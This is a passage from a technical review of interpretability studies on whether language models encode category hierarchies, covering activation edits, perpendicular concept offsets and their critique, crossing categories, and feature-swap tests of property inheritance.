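$$h\leftarrow h+\beta\lVert h\rVert\,(v_{c'}-v_c).$$

An edit succeeded if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one. For example, one edit changed the model's answer for Silvassa, a town in India, to Japan. Another, meant to change LeBron James from a basketball player to a tennis player, failed.

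There were two baselines. One used the plain average of a category's members as its vector, and the other was a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier. An SVM can't predict categories it has never seen, so the researchers let it train on some of the test data. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Score | Method | Places | Topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
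| Accuracy | Linear map | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy | SVM | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy | Averages | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Successful edits | Linear map | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Successful edits | SVM | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Successful edits | Averages | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The averages are the baseline closest to clustering, because they use whole activations. Their low accuracy suggests that ordinary comparisons can miss a hierarchy that the model represents. But some of the gap may arise because the activations weren't centred. The paper doesn't mention centring, and without it the component that all activations share can distort dot products.

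Performance was best when the map kept about 150 to 250 directions. The settings chosen for the four models ranged from 128 to 256, or 4–5% of the activation's dimensions. These figures describe the map more than the hierarchy, because one level has only 35 categories of people, and their 35 vectors span at most 35 dimensions however many directions the map keeps.

A map trained on one domain often assigned items correctly in another, but edits based on it worked much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. A category can therefore be readable along directions that have little influence on the model's answer.

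Sakata and colleagues also conclude that the domain-specific subspaces have a similar hierarchical structure. They compared the shapes of the clouds of category vectors by tracking how points merge and form loops as the linking distance grows. The average difference was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text. But the hierarchical clouds consisted of averaged, unit-length vectors that had passed through the inverse map, while the noun clouds consisted of raw activations. This processing alone could account for much of the gap between the two averages. Putting arbitrary categories through the same steps would be a better control.

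### What labels add and what they cost

Labels let a researcher ignore the many differences between items that have nothing to do with the taxonomy, and look for several classifications in the same activations. But the researcher will only find hierarchies that someone thought to look for, and a flexible method can find ones that aren't there.

The second problem is fairly small in this study, because the map comes from the model's own computation on eight examples and the tests use unseen branches. A control with shuffled labels would still help, especially since the accuracies in the table are averaged over levels without correcting for chance, and guessing correctly is much easier at levels with few categories.

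The choice of items and prompts also favoured a positive result. The researchers kept only items whose parent the model could pick correctly from a list, which for Llama 3.1 8B left 1,959 of 4,464 research topics. This filter is sensible for studying how a model stores what it knows, but the results then give little evidence of how much of the hierarchy the model knows. The main prompt asked for a "higher-level label" and gave five worked examples before the item appeared. The model may represent parent categories less clearly when it reads an item in ordinary text, such as Osaka in a travel guide.

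Correct links do not always make a consistent tree. In one example, the method correctly placed dolphin under Cetacea, the group of whales and dolphins, but then placed Cetacea under fish.

Recovering a taxonomy with a supervised method shows that the information is available in the activations, and successful edits also show that it can affect the output. A dendrogram built without labels that matches the taxonomy shows that the taxonomy accounts for many of the largest differences between items. This is harder to achieve than supervised recovery, so a failure is weaker evidence that the information is absent.

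### Perpendicular offsets

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, describe a form of hierarchy that depends on angles instead of nearest neighbours. They study unembeddings, a model's output vectors for tokens. First they whiten these vectors, which means centring them and rescaling the space so that they vary equally in all directions. If $\gamma(y)$ is the unembedding of token $y$, the whitened vector is

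$$g(y)=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y)-\mathbb E[\gamma]).$$

In Park and colleagues' theory, adding the vector $\ell_w$ for a concept such as "animal" to the model's final activation makes animal words more probable but doesn't favour mammals over birds. Adding it changes the log odds between two words $y$ and $y'$ by $\ell_w\cdot(g(y)-g(y'))$, so $\ell_w\cdot g(y)$ must be the same for all animal words. It is 0 for other words. Park and colleagues choose the length of $\ell_w$ so that the value for animal words is $\lVert\ell_w\rVert^2$.

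Now take a narrower concept $z$, such as "mammal". If its vector is a weighted average of mammal words, its dot product with $\ell_w$ is also $\lVert\ell_w\rVert^2$, and so

$$\ell_w\cdot(\ell_z-\ell_w)=0.$$

The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular offset. Park and colleagues proved this relation under their definitions and tested the theory on 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet in Gemma 2B. They estimated each category's vector from some of its words and projected other words onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for non-members, members left out of the estimate scored near 1 and random words near 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the unembeddings among the words. Results for Llama 3 8B were similar.

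A model could have exactly this geometry and still produce the wrong dendrogram if one animal is distinctive enough. Suppose that all offsets are perpendicular to one another and have a squared length of 1, except that the offset from canine to dog has a squared length of 9. The squared distance from wolf to dog is then $1+9=10$. From wolf to cat it is only 4, with the offsets to wolf, canine, feline and cat contributing 1 each. Average linkage joins cat to lion, then adds wolf, then dog, so it separates the canines even though the model represents the taxonomy perfectly.

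The opposite can happen too. Suppose whitening has made all token vectors perpendicular to one another and of length 1. Take any $m$ tokens as a category and any $m'$ of those as a subcategory, and use averages as their vectors. Then

$$\ell_w\cdot\ell_z=\frac{m'}{m\,m'}=\frac1m=\lVert\ell_w\rVert^2,$$

so the offset is perpendicular even if the categories are nonsense. Clustering would find no structure here, because every pair of tokens is equally far apart.

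*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* uses this argument against Park and colleagues, with invented categories named "blegg" and "rube". Its worked example adds the token vectors instead of averaging them, which makes one of the claimed relations false, but averaging them fixes this. Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular. The paper argues that they will still be nearly perpendicular, since the cosine similarity of two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.02. It also reports that running the original code on lists of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", gave much the same pictures as for animals, and so did using random unembeddings.

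However, high dimension alone can't explain the result. If a parent and child vector are unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the offset between them has a cosine similarity of about −0.71 with the parent, not 0. The offset is perpendicular to the parent only if the child's projection onto the parent equals the parent vector. In the nonsense categories, this happens because the same tokens go into both averages.

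One of the original paper's authors made a similar distinction in a comment on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique. The offsets weren't perpendicular with random parents, but they were with shuffled unembeddings, as long as the child's words remained a subset of the parent's. The critics were therefore right that overlapping word lists can produce the pattern. When the team then estimated parent and child vectors from separate words, the pattern disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones.

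Real animal words share a component that carries over to animal words left out of the estimate, so the longer critique goes too far in calling the findings "a trivial consequence" of whitening and high dimension. The component could still come from word co-occurrence.

The critics also object that the vectors for joy and sadness come out perpendicular, although the two are opposites. They report Park and colleagues' reply that some contexts should make both words more probable. This is reasonable, since a sentence that begins "She was overcome with" does so, but it means that the angle between two concept vectors does not measure how similar their meanings are.

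### Categories that cross

A model may also get a low score because it follows another valid classification. Groups in a dendrogram can't partly overlap, so a tree of dog, wolf, cat and lion that has a canine or feline group can't also have a domestic or wild group.

Activations don't have this limit. Give each animal two coordinates, the first for its biological family and the second for whether it is domestic:

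| | Family | Domestic or wild |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | $d$ |
| Wolf | 1 | $-d$ |
| Cat | −1 | $d$ |
| Lion | −1 | $-d$ |

The squared distance from dog to cat is 4, and from dog to wolf it is $4d^2$. With $d=0.9$, dog pairs with wolf and the tree matches biology. With $d=1.1$, dog pairs with cat, and the score for canines and felines drops from perfect to zero. Yet the first coordinate separates the two families without error in both cases. A prompt about pets might be enough to change the tree in this way.

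To prepare for this, a researcher can choose both classifications in advance and score the tree against each. The researcher can also subtract the average difference between domestic and wild animals and cluster what remains. This uses domestic and wild labels, but no labels for the classification under test.

The theory of Park and colleagues allows for crossing categories. In one of their examples, bird versus mammal and living in a house versus living in water can each have their own direction, because neither contrast is subordinate to the other. But most tests of hierarchy avoid crossing categories. Sakata and colleagues use only items with a single parent. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* also leaves out words with more than one sense among the candidate nouns. "Bat", for example, belongs with both mammals and sports equipment, and an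 average over both senses may be close to neither.

### Moving an item to another branch

To find out whether a model uses the nesting, a researcher can move an item to another branch and check which of its properties change. For example, the researcher could add the difference between the average bird and the average mammal to the activation for "dog", then ask questions such as these:

| Question about the dog | Expected result |
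|---|---|
| What covers its body? | Changes from fur to feathers |
| Does it have a backbone? | Stays the same, because birds and mammals are both vertebrates |
| Do people keep it as a pet? | Stays the same, because this is a fact about dogs |
| What is the first letter of its name? | Stays the same |

The questions should cover more than the category's name, because the edit could make the word "bird" more probable without changing anything else. The researcher should also try random directions of the same length and differences between arbitrary groups of animals. If the averages come from two branches of a dendrogram, the test applies to the recovered tree itself. A failed edit would be harder to interpret, since it might have used the wrong layer or pushed the activation outside the range the model can handle.

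The edits by Sakata and colleagues cover only part of this. The edits changed the parent that the model named, but the researchers didn't check whether Silvassa also acquired a Japanese currency or language, and they report no edits with random directions. The success rates also depend on the prompt. Qwen3 14B had low rates with the multiple-choice prompt, and they suggest that the representations behind its answers may not be linear. But with prompts of the form "X is a Y", the rate rose from 0.28 to 0.78 for people and from 0.12 to 0.47 for organisms, so the prompt format seems to explain much of the low success rate.

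Edits with plain category averages also worked better with these prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, they succeeded in 24% to 72% of cases, depending on the domain. This is encouraging for edits with cluster centres, which are also averages, though here the items were grouped by label before averaging.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* provides better evidence that properties change together. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers switched off the SAE features for one country and strengthened those for another, without changing the question. When they replaced China with Nigeria, the model answered a question about China's language with Nigeria's. Across ten countries, such swaps produced the new country's capital in 98% of cases, its currency in 93% and its language in 96%. But replacing one country with another should change all of these properties, so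 the experiment doesn't separate what a country shares with its region from what belongs to it alone.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of inheritance in *TaxoSAE*. They trained a stack of three SAEs, one for each level of a taxonomy, and reserved a feature for every category. One of their taxonomies had 18 animals in six classes, such as mammals and birds, under two top categories. The language model was GPT-2 small, which they had first trained on the facts and category links in the taxonomy.

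Replacing cow with eagle in "What covers a cow's body?" should produce "feathers". Swaps between individual animals gave the right answer 43.6% of the time. The researchers also swapped whole classes from different top categories. They counted a class swap as successful if the model's leading answers included everything true of the new class's members but not of the old one's. The success rate was 27.6%, compared with 25.5% for features selected from ordinary SAEs and 9.4% for arbitrary features, so the special training made little difference for animals. It helped more with a taxonomy of biographical relations, in which "birth city" falls under "place of birth". The success rate there was 41.8%, compared with 16.3% for the best alternative.

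Guo and colleagues also weakened the feature for one category until the model could answer at most 5% of that category's questions. Accuracy on other questions stayed between 91% and 100%. When they did the same with class features from ordinary SAEs, accuracy on other questions fell to 43% for animals. The first result shows that an edit to one branch can leave other branches intact. It doesn't show that a cow keeps its other properties when it stops being a mammal, because the other questions were about other animals.

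After a swap in the biographical taxonomy, the upper SAEs nearly always indicated the new item's broader categories. This is weak evidence about GPT-2, because those SAEs took the edited output of the level below as input and had learned to follow the taxonomy. GPT-2 had also learned the category links from explicit questions, so even perfect swaps would show only that a model can use a hierarchy it has been taught.

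Unlike these experiments, the edits to Qwen2.5 took their directions from a tree recovered without labels, but they used only the tree's lowest clusters.
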